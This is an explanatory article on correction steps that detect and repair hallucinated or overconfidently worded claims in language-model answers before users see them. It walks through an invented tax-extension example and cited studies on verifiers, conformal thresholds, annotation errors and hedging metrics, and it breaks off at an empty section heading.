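# Correcting Faulty AI Advice Before Users See It, and Testing the Correction Offline

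## What a correction step does

A correction step is the part of an AI system that checks a language model's finished draft answer and may change or withhold it before the user sees it. Language models write fluently even when they have no grounds for what they write, so a reader usually cannot spot an invented date or an overly firm promise by its style. Researchers call the invented material hallucination, and most of their work on it stops at detection. Because flagging a faulty answer does nothing for the person reading it, as Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) point out in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, something also has to act on the flag. Microsoft sells a correction feature in Azure AI Content Safety, its safety service for AI applications, that finds and changes unsupported text before users see it. Research papers call the same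 idea post-hoc correction, verify-and-revise, or repair.

Many of the systems that need correcting already use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component fetches passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. This makes invented content less common but doesn't eliminate it, because the model can still ignore a passage, misread it or add to it.

### One answer from draft to delivery

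Suppose that on 14 April 2026 a US taxpayer asks a chatbot what she would gain from an extension of the filing deadline. (The exchange is invented; the tax rules are real.) The model drafts this:

> An extension gives you until October 15 to file your federal return, if you request it by April 15. It also gives you until October 15 to pay what you owe. Your state may allow you the same extra time. If you are due a refund, the IRS will issue it within 21 days.

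The detector reads the draft first and decides whether the answer as a whole needs attention. This saves work because only flagged answers go further, but any faulty answer it misses is left uncorrected. In the experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the detector flagged 916 of 2,700 test answers. The other 1,784 went through unchanged, and human annotators had found unsupported content in 203 of those. Some designs have no detector. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, sent every answer to the next stage.

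Next, a splitter divides the answer into claims, each a single factual statement that a checker can examine alone. The tax draft has four sentences but five claims, because the first sentence contains both a filing date and a condition for getting it. Splitting lets the system correct the wrong part of a sentence and keep the rest. Masimov and colleagues also had the splitter label each claim as general or specific to the patient, because no guideline can confirm what a particular patient's scan showed. A tax system would similarly need to label a claim such as "you owe $1,200" as specific to the user.

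The verifier then checks each claim against evidence, in this case a reminder published the same day by the US tax agency, the IRS (2026). The reminder confirms the October date and the April condition. It also says that the extension covers filing but not payment, so the draft's second sentence is wrong. A taxpayer who believed that sentence could face penalties and interest. The reminder doesn't mention state taxes.

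Designers disagree about what silence should mean. The cardiology verifier returned one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or unverifiable), and the system rewrote only refuted claims, so a sentence like the one about state tax would survive. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, passed on both false and unverified claims, the latter for removal, and their system would drop it. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a number instead. Their verifier, asked whether the source supports a claim, produces a probability for "Yes" and one for "No", and the score is

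P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

Any claim that scored below 0.50 went to repair. The score ranks claims by how well the source seems to support them, but it is not a calibrated probability, so claims that score 0.8 are not necessarily supported 80% of the time.

A rewriter, the model that produces changed text, now takes over the failed claims. For the payment sentence it might write: "It does not give you more time to pay: the tax you owe is always due on April 15." (Deleting the sentence, pasting in the IRS's own words or withholding the whole answer are the main alternatives, and each loses something different.)

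That new sentence is better than the old one and still not right, which is why a careful design includes a second check. Mulakkayala and colleagues put a gate after the rewriter that looks for numbers, dates and names absent from the source, and then runs the verifier again on the edited text. The first half of the gate would pass the new sentence, since "April 15" does appear in the IRS reminder. The trouble is the word "always". The same reminder lists exceptions, among them some federally declared disaster areas, where taxpayers may get more time to pay as well as to file. If the second verification catches this, the system can try again or fall back on a plainer edit. What the taxpayer finally receives might read:

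> If you request an extension by April 15, you have until October 15 to file your federal return. For most taxpayers, any tax owed is still due on April 15. The IRS issues most refunds in fewer than 21 days, but some take longer.

### Two different faults

The correction step also changed the refund sentence, which was probably true, because the word "will" presented a likely outcome as certain. According to the IRS's *Tax filing season progressing smoothly with timely refund processing* (2026), the agency issued over 80 percent of refunds in less than 21 days in the season up to 20 March. When the IRS (2026) opened the season in January, it said more cautiously that most refunds are issued in fewer than 21 days and that returns needing additional review take longer.

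The draft contained two kinds of fault. A claim is unsupported if the evidence consulted does not back it, whether or not it is true. An overconfident statement is worded more strongly than its evidence or its chance of being right justifies. The usual remedy for overconfidence is a hedge, a word or phrase such as "probably" or "most" that makes a statement less certain.

| Statement in the draft | Does the evidence back the content? | Is the wording too strong? | Fault |
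|---|---|---|---|
| An extension gives you until October 15 to file, if you request it by April 15. | Yes | No | None |
| Your state may allow you the same extra time. | No: the evidence is silent | No: "may" promises little | Unsupported only |
| The IRS will issue any refund within 21 days. | Yes, as the usual case | Yes | Overconfident only |
| The extension gives you until October 15 to pay. | No: the evidence contradicts it | Yes | Both |

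A verifier's documents may be outdated or incomplete, so a claim they don't support can still be true. Confusing "unsupported" with "false" is easy and leads to mistakes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that gives the new holder's name is correct even though the passage doesn't support it, while one that copies the old name is faithful to the passage but wrong about the world. The same problem occurred in the cardiology study. Its verifier refuted claims 606 times on first reading, and in 50 of those cases an outside source showed that the claim was correct and nothing in the system's own documents directly contradicted it. In another 37 cases, the claim followed a different version of the guideline from the one on file.

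The two faults are also harder to separate than the table implies. A strict verifier could refute "the IRS will issue any refund within 21 days" as a factual error if the source mentions delays. Masimov and colleagues in effect took this strict reading. Of the 59 distinct errors that their clinical expert confirmed, 14 were errors of strength or logic, such as "should be considered" strengthened to "is recommended". That makes sense for clinical guidelines, which grade their recommendations, so the strength of the advice is part of its content. Most subjects have no such grading, so a system needs a separate way to measure wording. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has a model rate how assertive a statement sounds from 0.0 to 1.0, with "almost certain" above "very good chance". The rating does not measure truth, so it cannot be used alone to decide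 that a sentence is faulty. The system also needs the evidence to determine that firm wording is justified for the October filing date but not for the 21-day refund.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting an answer as overconfident only when it is both strongly worded and wrong. By that definition, 15.22% of the strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, now an old model, were overconfident. The refund sentence would be overconfident only if the refund came late, whereas the broader definition faults its wording either way. The broader definition suits a correction step better, because the step must act before anyone knows when the refund will come.

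### The verifier acts, the judge measures

Researchers who test a correction step often use another model, the judge, to label answers as good or faulty. The judge is easy to confuse with the verifier because both compare text with evidence, and sometimes they are the same model. Mulakkayala and colleagues, for example, used Qwen-2.5-32B for both jobs. If the verifier wrongly refutes the October filing date, the taxpayer receives a changed answer, whereas the same mistake by a judge afterwards leaves her answer unchanged but causes the researchers to publish a wrong error rate.

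If one model serves as both verifier and judge, it may miss the same error in both roles. Mulakkayala and colleagues therefore added two judges from other model families, and they describe all three judges as "measurement instruments" rather than as a source of truth. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, describe a "jury" of two models that votes on whether evidence contradicts a claim. Despite its name, the jury is a verifier, because its votes decide which claims the system revises. Xie and Ni took their rewriter from a third family for much the same reason that others use judges from different families.

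### What it offers over retraining, and what it costs

The alternative to correcting answers one at a time is to train the model to make fewer mistakes. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that this is often infeasible when the model is very large or closed, meaning that its owner does not release the internal weights. A hospital or tax adviser that rents a model over the internet has no weights to retrain. A correction step needs only the model's output text, which is why Huang counts repairing a closed model's output among the uses of revision. It can also apply new rules as soon as someone replaces the source documents. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a draft names version 2.1 of a product, the source document lists 2.2, and the correction feature returns the sentence with 2.2.

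A correction step can also record why it changed an answer. For each claim, the cardiology system stored a verdict, the passage cited and a one-line reason, and it linked each rewrite to the claims that had prompted it. An operator with such a log could show the taxpayer which sentence the system changed and which line of the IRS reminder led to the change. Retraining doesn't produce a comparable record for a single answer. But a correction step doesn't change the model, so the model may write the same bad draft for the next person who asks about extensions, and the step will have to catch it again.

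A correction step also takes time, which matters more in a live chat than in a laboratory. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that checking a long answer claim by claim can take more than 100 seconds. They trained a single small model to extract and verify all the claims together, and it ran 6.6 times faster. At that speed, a 100-second check would still take about 15 seconds.

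Cost is a smaller concern. Masimov and colleagues paid $0.0165 for each run of their pipeline. Their experiment ran every question twelve times, which brought the cost to $0.198 per question. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports a cost of $149.82 for 27,751 checks of medical claims with GPT-5.4, or about half a cent per claim. At that rate, verifying the five claims in the tax draft would cost less than three cents. That rate is for batch processing, so a service with a user waiting may pay more.

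The last drawback is correction harm, an error that the correction step introduces. Suppose the verifier looks up the October filing date and finds a paragraph about the automatic extension to June 15 for military personnel abroad. It marks the correct date as false, and the rewriter changes October to June. In the cardiology study, the final answers from 1,920 runs still contained 49 genuine errors, and correction had introduced 17 of them (35%). The system removed far more errors than it added, but a user who receives an added error would have been better off with the draft.

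### Better text, different reliance, better decisions

People who build correction steps usually want users to end up better off, but a lower error rate doesn't prove that they do. Three questions need separate answers: whether the corrected text is better than the draft, whether people rely on it differently, and whether they make better decisions.

Reliance means acting on advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour rather than a feeling and distinguishes it from trust, since a person who is short of time may act on an answer she half doubts. Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Researchers measure it by observing what people do.

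The taxpayer's corrected text is plainly better because it no longer tells her that she can pay in October, but it may not improve how she relies on the advice or what she decides. The new hedges ("most taxpayers", "some take longer") might lead her to discount the whole answer, including the payment date, which she most needs to believe. Or the clean, careful wording might make her trust the next answer too much, when the detector has missed an error in it. Even if she relies on the corrected text as she should, her decision may not improve, because she may already have known the payment date or have no money to pay with until June.

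An offline test runs the correction step on stored prompts and answers without showing users the result. It can assess whether the text improved, but not whether people would rely on it differently or make different decisions, because the stored data contain no record of what a person would have done with the corrected version. A low error count alone also doesn't make the text better. Mulakkayala and colleagues measured how many answers their judges still found faulty and how much of the original text survived, but not whether the result was complete, helpful or fluent. Although all their repair methods lowered the judged error rate, they declined to say that any of them was better for readers.

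## Finding claims that the evidence does not support

The usual method for finding unsupported claims was first used to grade models, not to correct them. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a model-written biography into single facts and measures the share that a reference text supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) extends this method to long answers in general and has the verifier search for its own evidence. Systems from 2025 and 2026 still split answers into claims and verify each one. They differ mostly in the scorer. Some prompt a general language model, while others use a small model trained for this task.

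### From answer to verdict

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows one example through the whole procedure. A company offers a 14-day free trial only to new users who verify their identity, and they may extend it once by seven days. A chatbot tells a customer that the trial is open to all users, requires no verification, lasts 14 days, can be extended once by seven days if the user is new and verified, and includes priority email support.

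The splitter turns this sentence into five claims. Each claim must make sense alone, so "it" becomes "the free trial". Each must also keep any negation, number, date or word such as "may", because losing one changes what the verifier checks. In the tax draft, a splitter that dropped "if you request it by April 15" would produce a false claim that the draft never made. RT4CHART's splitter receives the answer but not the source, so the source cannot influence how it splits the answer.

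Yu and colleagues split answers into claims sentence by sentence. They also tried splitting the whole answer at once. On question answering, this raised precision from 0.735 to 0.755 but cut recall from 0.892 to 0.830. It also lost the link a rewriter needs between each claim and the sentence it came from. Mulakkayala and colleagues, who split answers with fixed rules, had a similar problem and could not match 1,005 of their 7,926 claims to a position in the original answers.

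The system then sets aside claims specific to the user, like the patient details in the cardiology study, and advice such as "consider asking an accountant", which is not a factual claim. It cannot check either, so both reach the user unchecked.

Checking the remaining claims requires evidence. For each claim, Masimov and colleagues retrieved the five guideline passages closest in meaning. They had split the same guidelines both into 525 larger passages and into 1,035 smaller ones that each held a single recommendation, because the relevant line is hard to find in a large passage and lacks context in a very small one. Yu and colleagues didn't need to search because they already had the source text. Their verifier reads it through a sliding window of 25 sentences, with 10 sentences of overlap between windows. When they shortened the window to 15 sentences and kept the same overlap, precision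 fell from 0.77 to 0.64.

Short windows cause false alarms because the support for a claim can be spread across several places. For example, to confirm that verified new users can extend the trial, a verifier must combine the rule on eligibility with the rule on extensions. RT4CHART therefore checks every claim a second time against the full text. The second check caught more faults on both of Yu and colleagues' test sets, but precision on the larger one fell from 0.811 to 0.781.

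Each claim gets one of three verdicts. In the example, the source contradicts the first two claims, supports the next two and does not mention email support. One bad claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

Other verifiers give each claim a score instead. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared prompted language models with small entailment models, which learn to judge whether one text follows from another. On biographies, an entailment model that read the whole reference matched or beat the prompted models. Chen and colleagues report that entailment models use over 100 times less computation, although their own estimates for a single call imply about 29 times less than the model they name. With prompted models, asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several replies helped. Larger scoring models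 were not reliably better.

Yu and colleagues compared RT4CHART with two simpler detectors. The first, *LettuceDetect* (2025), is a small model trained to tag unsupported words. The second is a service sold by the company Vectara that returns one consistency score for the whole answer. They tested all three on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, a benchmark of stored answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages.

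| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision / recall | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.845 / 0.718 | 0.781 / 0.920 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 / 0.233 | 0.907 / 0.545 |
| Vectara | 1.000 / 0.269 | 0.894 / 0.608 |

Checking claim by claim finds far more of the faulty answers but also raises more false alarms. Yu and colleagues relabelled RAGTruth-Enhance themselves, using a language model to choose which answers to review, which may favour a detector built on language models, such as RT4CHART. But RT4CHART also has the highest recall on RAGTruth++, which another group produced.

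### When there is no document to check against

A chatbot that answers from memory may have no source text, and then the signal has to come from models themselves.

One option is to ask the same model the same question again. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, rests on the idea that a made-up date will change from one answer to the next. In Yu and colleagues' version, the model writes ten more answers, and a prompt is used to check whether each one supports the original. Support counts as 0, lack of support as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. An average above 0.5 marks the original answer as suspect.

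Repeated sampling misses a falsehood that the model repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors. As models get larger, their inconsistent errors become much rarer, while their self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or increase. So the share of errors that repeated sampling can catch should shrink as models improve. In the test by Yu and colleagues, every RAGTruth-Enhance answer that SelfCheckGPT flagged was faulty, but it flagged only 17% of the faulty ones. All the samples in that test came from the same source passages, and a model that misreads a passage once may well misread it the same way again.

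Asking several different models should help, since they don't all make the same mistakes. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes a system that rewords the question several times and sends each version to a randomly chosen model. A verifier compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. Each comparison scores 0 for agreement, 0.5 for insufficient information and 1 for contradiction, and the sentence's score is a weighted average of these. If any sentence scores high enough, the system labels the whole answer non-factual.

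On 847 questions with human labels, this method reached a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 53.2% for whole answers, compared with 73.7% and 53.5% for SelfCheckGPT. The same system restricted to samples from one model scored 77.2% and 51.8%, so using several models mainly improved precision. Recall should have risen much more if different models exposed each other's self-consistent errors. Adding further models, whether weaker or stronger, left recall at 53.5%. The remaining errors probably include falsehoods that many models have learned from similar training text, and details that no other sample mentions.

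The remaining option is to examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A classifier can learn which patterns in them tend to accompany false statements. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) is an early example. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside SelfCheckGPT among checks on a finished answer.

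Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a second network to convert the activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any word. They keep each feature's highest value in the answer, select the features that carry the most information about the human labels, and fit a simple model that adds up their contributions. They report the AUC, the chance that a faulty answer receives a higher score than a sound one (0.5 is guessing). On RAGTruth answers from two sizes of Llama 2, it was 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.71 and 0.80 for SAPLMA.

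These classifiers need access to the model's internals, which rules out most rented models, and they need labelled answers to learn from. Xiong and colleagues' features don't carry over from one model to another, although a detector built on one model can check text written by another. *LEMON* (2026) uses attention maps, which record how strongly the model links each word to the others, and is meant to monitor new models without retraining. Xiong and colleagues tested with source passages in the model's input, so their figures may not hold for answers the model gives without such passages.

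A classifier of this kind is likely to miss a falsehood that the model learned as fact, because recalling it may look no different inside the model from recalling something true. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that all four types of detection method it tried performed poorly on self-consistent errors. Adding the internal states of a second model improved detection, because such errors often differ between models. This is in slight tension with the flat recall that Goel and colleagues found, though they compared models' written answers, not their activations.

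### Why most alarms can be false

Precision depends on how common faults are, as well as on the detector. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and the detector catches 80% of the faulty answers but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 80 faulty answers and 90 sound ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong and its precision is 80/170, or 47%.

Now suppose that the model improves and only 20 answers in 1,000 are faulty. At the same rates the detector catches 16 and flags 98 of the 980 sound ones, so precision is 16/114, or 14%. In general, if b is the share of answers that are faulty, r the recall and f the share of sound answers flagged,

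precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

The detector that Mulakkayala and colleagues used had rates close to those. It caught 78.5% of the faulty answers and flagged 176 of 1,757 clean ones, or 10%. Its precision was still 80.8%, because 35% of the answers in the test set were faulty. The first column below is close to that result, and the others show what happens at the same rates when faults are rarer.

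| Out of 1,000 answers | 350 faulty | 100 faulty | 20 faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged (80%) | 280 | 80 | 16 |
| Sound answers flagged (10%) | 65 | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 81% | 47% | 14% |

The column that applies to a live service depends on how often its answers are faulty. RAGTruth's answers come from six older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 (*LUMINA*, 2025). A current model with good documents probably makes fewer errors, so the detector's precision is likely to be lower in live use than on RAGTruth. An operator can take the recall and false-alarm rates from the benchmark, estimate the share of faulty answers from a labelled sample of its own traffic, and recalculate precision. Recall and false-alarm rates may also differ in live use, since subtler errors are harder to catch.

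Low precision does more harm when a flag means withholding the answer than when it means checking the answer more carefully. With 20 faulty answers in 1,000, the detector flags 114 answers and misses 4 of the faulty ones. This is useful for checking, because 114 answers need a more careful check instead of 1,000. But withholding the flagged answers would deprive 98 people of a sound answer to protect 16 from a faulty one. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, the detector could flag at most 16 of the 980 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of 1.6%.

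Splitting an answer into claims makes this worse. If the verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound claims and its mistakes are independent, 37% of answers with nine claims, all sound, would have at least one claim sent to repair (1 − 0.95⁹). Nine claims is about the average in the answers that Mulakkayala and colleagues split.

### Setting the threshold

A claim passes if its support score meets a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported claims but also flags more supported ones by mistake. When Mulakkayala and colleagues raised theirs from 0.10 to 0.90, recall rose from 79% to 91% while precision fell from 46% to 33%.

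The right setting depends on the use, because the harm from each kind of error varies. If leaving a fault in place is nine times as bad as needlessly changing a sound claim, the system should change a claim whenever the chance that it is faulty exceeds one in ten. The ratio might be higher for a payment deadline and much lower for a remark about a restaurant's decor. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, but most support scores are not calibrated.

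Conformal methods avoid that difficulty because they work with any score, however poorly calibrated. They use labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps errors below a stated rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies the idea to claims by removing the least certain ones until the rest are reliable enough.

For example, a labelled answer might have four claims that score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, with only the claim at 0.60 wrong. If the system keeps claims that score above the threshold, the lowest safe threshold for this answer is 0.60. The system then also removes the true claim at 0.40, because it scores lower than the false one. An answer with no wrong claims gets the lowest possible threshold.

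The operator repeats this for n labelled answers and sorts the n thresholds from lowest to highest. To keep the error rate at or below α, it picks the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 50 labelled answers and a permitted error rate of 10%, k is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46, so the 46th lowest threshold applies to every new answer. If the new answer is of the same kind as the 50 labelled ones, its own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places among theirs. The chance that it falls at or below the 46th is therefore 46/51, or 90.2%. When it does, every claim that survives is correct, because raising a threshold can only remove claims, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes.

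Using GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of wholly correct outputs from 30% to 80% on biographies and from 78% to 93% on a set of search questions, while keeping most of the claims. The guarantee holds only on average over all answers, so a system that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on a topic such as state taxes. With 50 labelled answers, the guaranteed rate cannot exceed 50/51, or about 98%. An answer also counts as correct if the system has removed everything from it, because nothing false remains. Chen and colleagues found that strict settings left many outputs empty.

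The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases so closely that nobody could tell which came first, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Chen and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by setting the threshold with 50 human-labelled claims that GPT-4 had written, then applying it to answers from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of correct outputs could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible fabricated ones, and the share of correct outputs dropped sharply. Adding enough fabricated claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but many more outputs were empty.

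Much smaller changes can be enough. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) kept the same questions and trained models and changed only the numerical precision at which the model runs, which operators lower to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. On a multiple-choice test, the method was supposed to give a short list containing the right option 90% of the time. When calibration and use had the same settings, it averaged 90.2% over eight small models. When the settings differed, the average was 63.9% and the worst case was 50.8%.

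These were multiple-choice and classification tasks, not claims in long answers. On some datasets, a mismatch did little damage or made the lists more cautious than necessary. But the operator gets no warning from the method when the guarantee no longer holds, so an operator who relies on it has to recalibrate after changing the model, its settings or its documents. The questions can also change over time, so the answers a tax service labelled in January may not resemble those it gives in April.

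### The labels are imperfect too

Every figure so far depends on somebody's labels. Many rely on RAGTruth because, according to *CORTEX* (2026), it is the only public benchmark of its kind in which people have marked the faulty passages finely enough to test detection word by word. Its labelled responses, about 18,000 in all, summarise news, answer everyday questions or describe businesses from structured data. *RAGTruth* (2024) counts information that the source doesn't mention as a fault, even if it may be true.

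The annotators still missed many faults. In 2025 the company Blue Guardrails had two people independently relabel 408 of the answers, and the number of faulty passages rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then checked 2,675 answers from the test portion. A language model flagged 1,546 of them as mislabeled, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They found at least one fault in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as clean. About 1,750 answers in the test portion were originally marked as clean, so more than a third of those may be faulty. Under the new labels, 1.68 times as many answers are faulty.

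The new labels would still miss most faults that both the language model and the first annotators overlooked, because Yu and colleagues kept the old label wherever the model agreed with it. They spot-checked only 70 of those answers and found over 98% of them right.

When annotators miss faults, a detector's measured precision is too low because its correct flags on those faults count as false alarms. Its measured recall can be too high because unmarked faults that it also missed aren't counted. This may explain part of the verifier's 40% precision in the Leiden study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, though hardly all of it, since the cardiology verifier's precision was only 45% to 51% when people audited its flags one by one. Missing labels also affect conformal thresholds, since a guarantee that 90% of answers are correct accounts only for the faults the annotators noticed.

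More careful annotation helps only up to a point. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that after two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Machine labels tend instead to mark too much as unsupported. *LEMON* used a language model to extend RAGTruth to answers from newer models, and a manual check found mostly this kind of error, especially in list-like answers.

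Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 passages they added, which the first annotators had missed. The largest group, 39%, were generalisations beyond the source. For example, one source called a country the easiest place from which to enter another, and the answer called it a "common route". Another 25% were errors of number or logic. One source reported that 100 people were ill, 95 of them passengers and 5 crew, but the answer said 100 passengers and 5 crew. In 8%, the model relied on its background knowledge instead of the text, as when it changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe. All of these errors read smoothly, so a tired annotator could easily miss them.

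A further 18% were inferences that the answer stated as fact. In one case, the source noted that a fraternity suing a magazine for defamation would have to establish damages, but the answer said the fraternity could not show any financial harm. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can miss such shifts because it may treat a cautious statement and a firm one about the same thing as equivalent.

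## Finding and rewording overconfident statements

A verifier that ignores how firmly a claim is worded would pass the refund sentence in the tax draft. To catch overconfident wording, a correction step needs one number for the confidence behind each statement and another for the confidence its wording conveys to a reader.

### Measuring the gap

Confidence in a statement is usually estimated by resampling, which means asking the model the same question repeatedly, as SelfCheckGPT does to flag suspect answers. Here the share of new answers that agree with the statement, often out of 10 or 20, determines how firmly to word it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of new answers that don't contradict the statement. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reverses SelfCheckGPT's scores so that full agreement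 counts as 1.

Researchers call the confidence that wording conveys its decisiveness. It also runs from 0 to 1, with "possible" near the middle and "certain" near the top. If C is the confidence behind a statement and D is its decisiveness, the average gap for an answer with N statements is

gap = (|D₁ − C₁| + |D₂ − C₂| + … + |D_N − C_N|) / N.

Here is the formula applied to three statements about the tax extension, with invented values.

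| Statement | Confidence behind it (C) | Decisiveness (D) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have until October 15 to file. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The IRS will issue any refund within 21 days. | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| You probably need to request the extension by April 15. | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The average gap is 0.65/3, or 0.22. Papers usually report 1 minus the average gap, here 0.78, and call it faithfulness. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so the needless "probably" adds almost as much to the average as the overconfident "will". A system meant to catch only overconfidence would keep the sign of D − C and flag just the refund sentence. Replacing "will" with "is likely to" cuts the refund gap to 0.05 if readers take the new wording as 0.65. Deleting "probably" as well closes the other gap and lowers the average to 0.02.

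A model may be sure of most answers in a test set, and firm wording suits those answers. Researchers therefore sort answers into ten groups by confidence, average the faithfulness within each group, and then average the groups to get a score called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). A model that always sounds certain has D = 1, so its faithfulness equals C and its cMFG is about 0.5. A model that called every answer "possible", with D = 0.5, would score about 0.75, because confidence values spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. So a cMFG in the 0.70s doesn't prove that a model's hedging varies with its confidence, even though Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence.

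### Estimating what a reader hears

How decisive a sentence sounds depends on how readers interpret it, but asking people to rate every sentence would take too long, so most researchers prompt a language model judge with a few rated examples. Liu, Yona and colleagues inserted hedges into 300 short answers and compared the judge's scores with average human ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.665 with their prompt and 0.210 with an older scoring method. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* reports a correlation of 0.884 on short texts with a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

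A small dedicated model may do better. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four language models write hedged answers and paid crowd workers to rate the confidence of 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. A small model trained on some of these ratings had a typical error of about 7 points on the rest, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. It also scored a whole benchmark in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took 678. However, the researchers kept only 12,762 of 50,000 ratings and discarded those far from the average for their confidence level. The small model therefore predicts a consensus, and its error for any one reader would be larger.

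Knowing whether an edit raised or lowered certainty is often enough to test a rewriter. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) show a judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, the original and edited text without saying which is which, and ask which sounds more certain. They ask again with the order reversed and count contradictory replies as a tie. The judge had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human view, compared with 0.34 for the typical human annotator.

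### Faithful wording and calibrated wording

Wording is faithful if it matches the model's own confidence, and calibrated if it matches how often such statements are right. It can be either one without the other.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong filing date in 95 of 100 samples, so C is 0.95. Eikema and colleagues use "certain" for any confidence above 0.90, so a faithful rewriter keeps the firm wording. If "certain" conveys 1.00, the gap is 0.05, and the false sentence gets a nearly perfect faithfulness score of 0.95. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent a model from being confidently wrong.

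A calibrated rewriter would need answers labelled right or wrong. Suppose the operator collects 100 answers with 95% agreement and finds that 70 are right. The rewriter would then word every answer with that level of agreement as "likely". The 70 right answers would lose their certain wording along with the 30 wrong ones, because the rewriter can't distinguish between them.

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by the confidence they convey, and the error is the average gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right, weighted by group size. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Tao and colleagues found an error of 0.48 for GPT-5-mini. Telling the model to hedge if uncertain reduced the error only to 0.34.

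Improving calibration does not necessarily improve faithfulness, or vice versa. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models and found that for nine of them the correlation between cMFG, a measure of faithfulness, and calibration error was weaker than 0.25. One calibration method, Shifting Attention to Relevance, lowered GPT-4o-mini's cMFG from 0.57 to 0.13 on PopQA, a set of factual questions such as who directed a film. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) accordingly treats faithfulness as a separate question from calibration, which was the focus of most earlier training work.

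Someone asking about a deadline wants to know whether the date is right, so calibrated wording serves her better than faithful wording if the operator has enough labelled answers. Faithful wording needs no labels, and it still improves on a model that sounds certain about everything. With either approach, the verifier should check the content first, because a hedged wrong answer, such as "October 15 is probably the date to pay", is still bad advice.

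### Prompting alone: MetaFaith

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to hedge. Across ten datasets, Liu, Yona and colleagues found average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54 when they gave no instruction about uncertainty. Choosing the best of four simple instructions for each dataset raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

MetaFaith uses a more elaborate instruction. It gives a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a master prompt for writing instructions that draw on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most effective instructions describe the model receiving them as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedged language. The operator puts these instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's question. MetaFaith therefore affects how the model writes the draft rather than editing a finished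 one.

On PopQA, this raised GPT-4o-mini's cMFG from 0.57 with a simple instruction to 0.75. Without the description of metacognition, the examples of hedging reached 0.68 or 0.69, so they account for about two thirds of the gain. People preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time. That is better evidence than the cMFG of 0.75, which a model could match by constantly using "possible".

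### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

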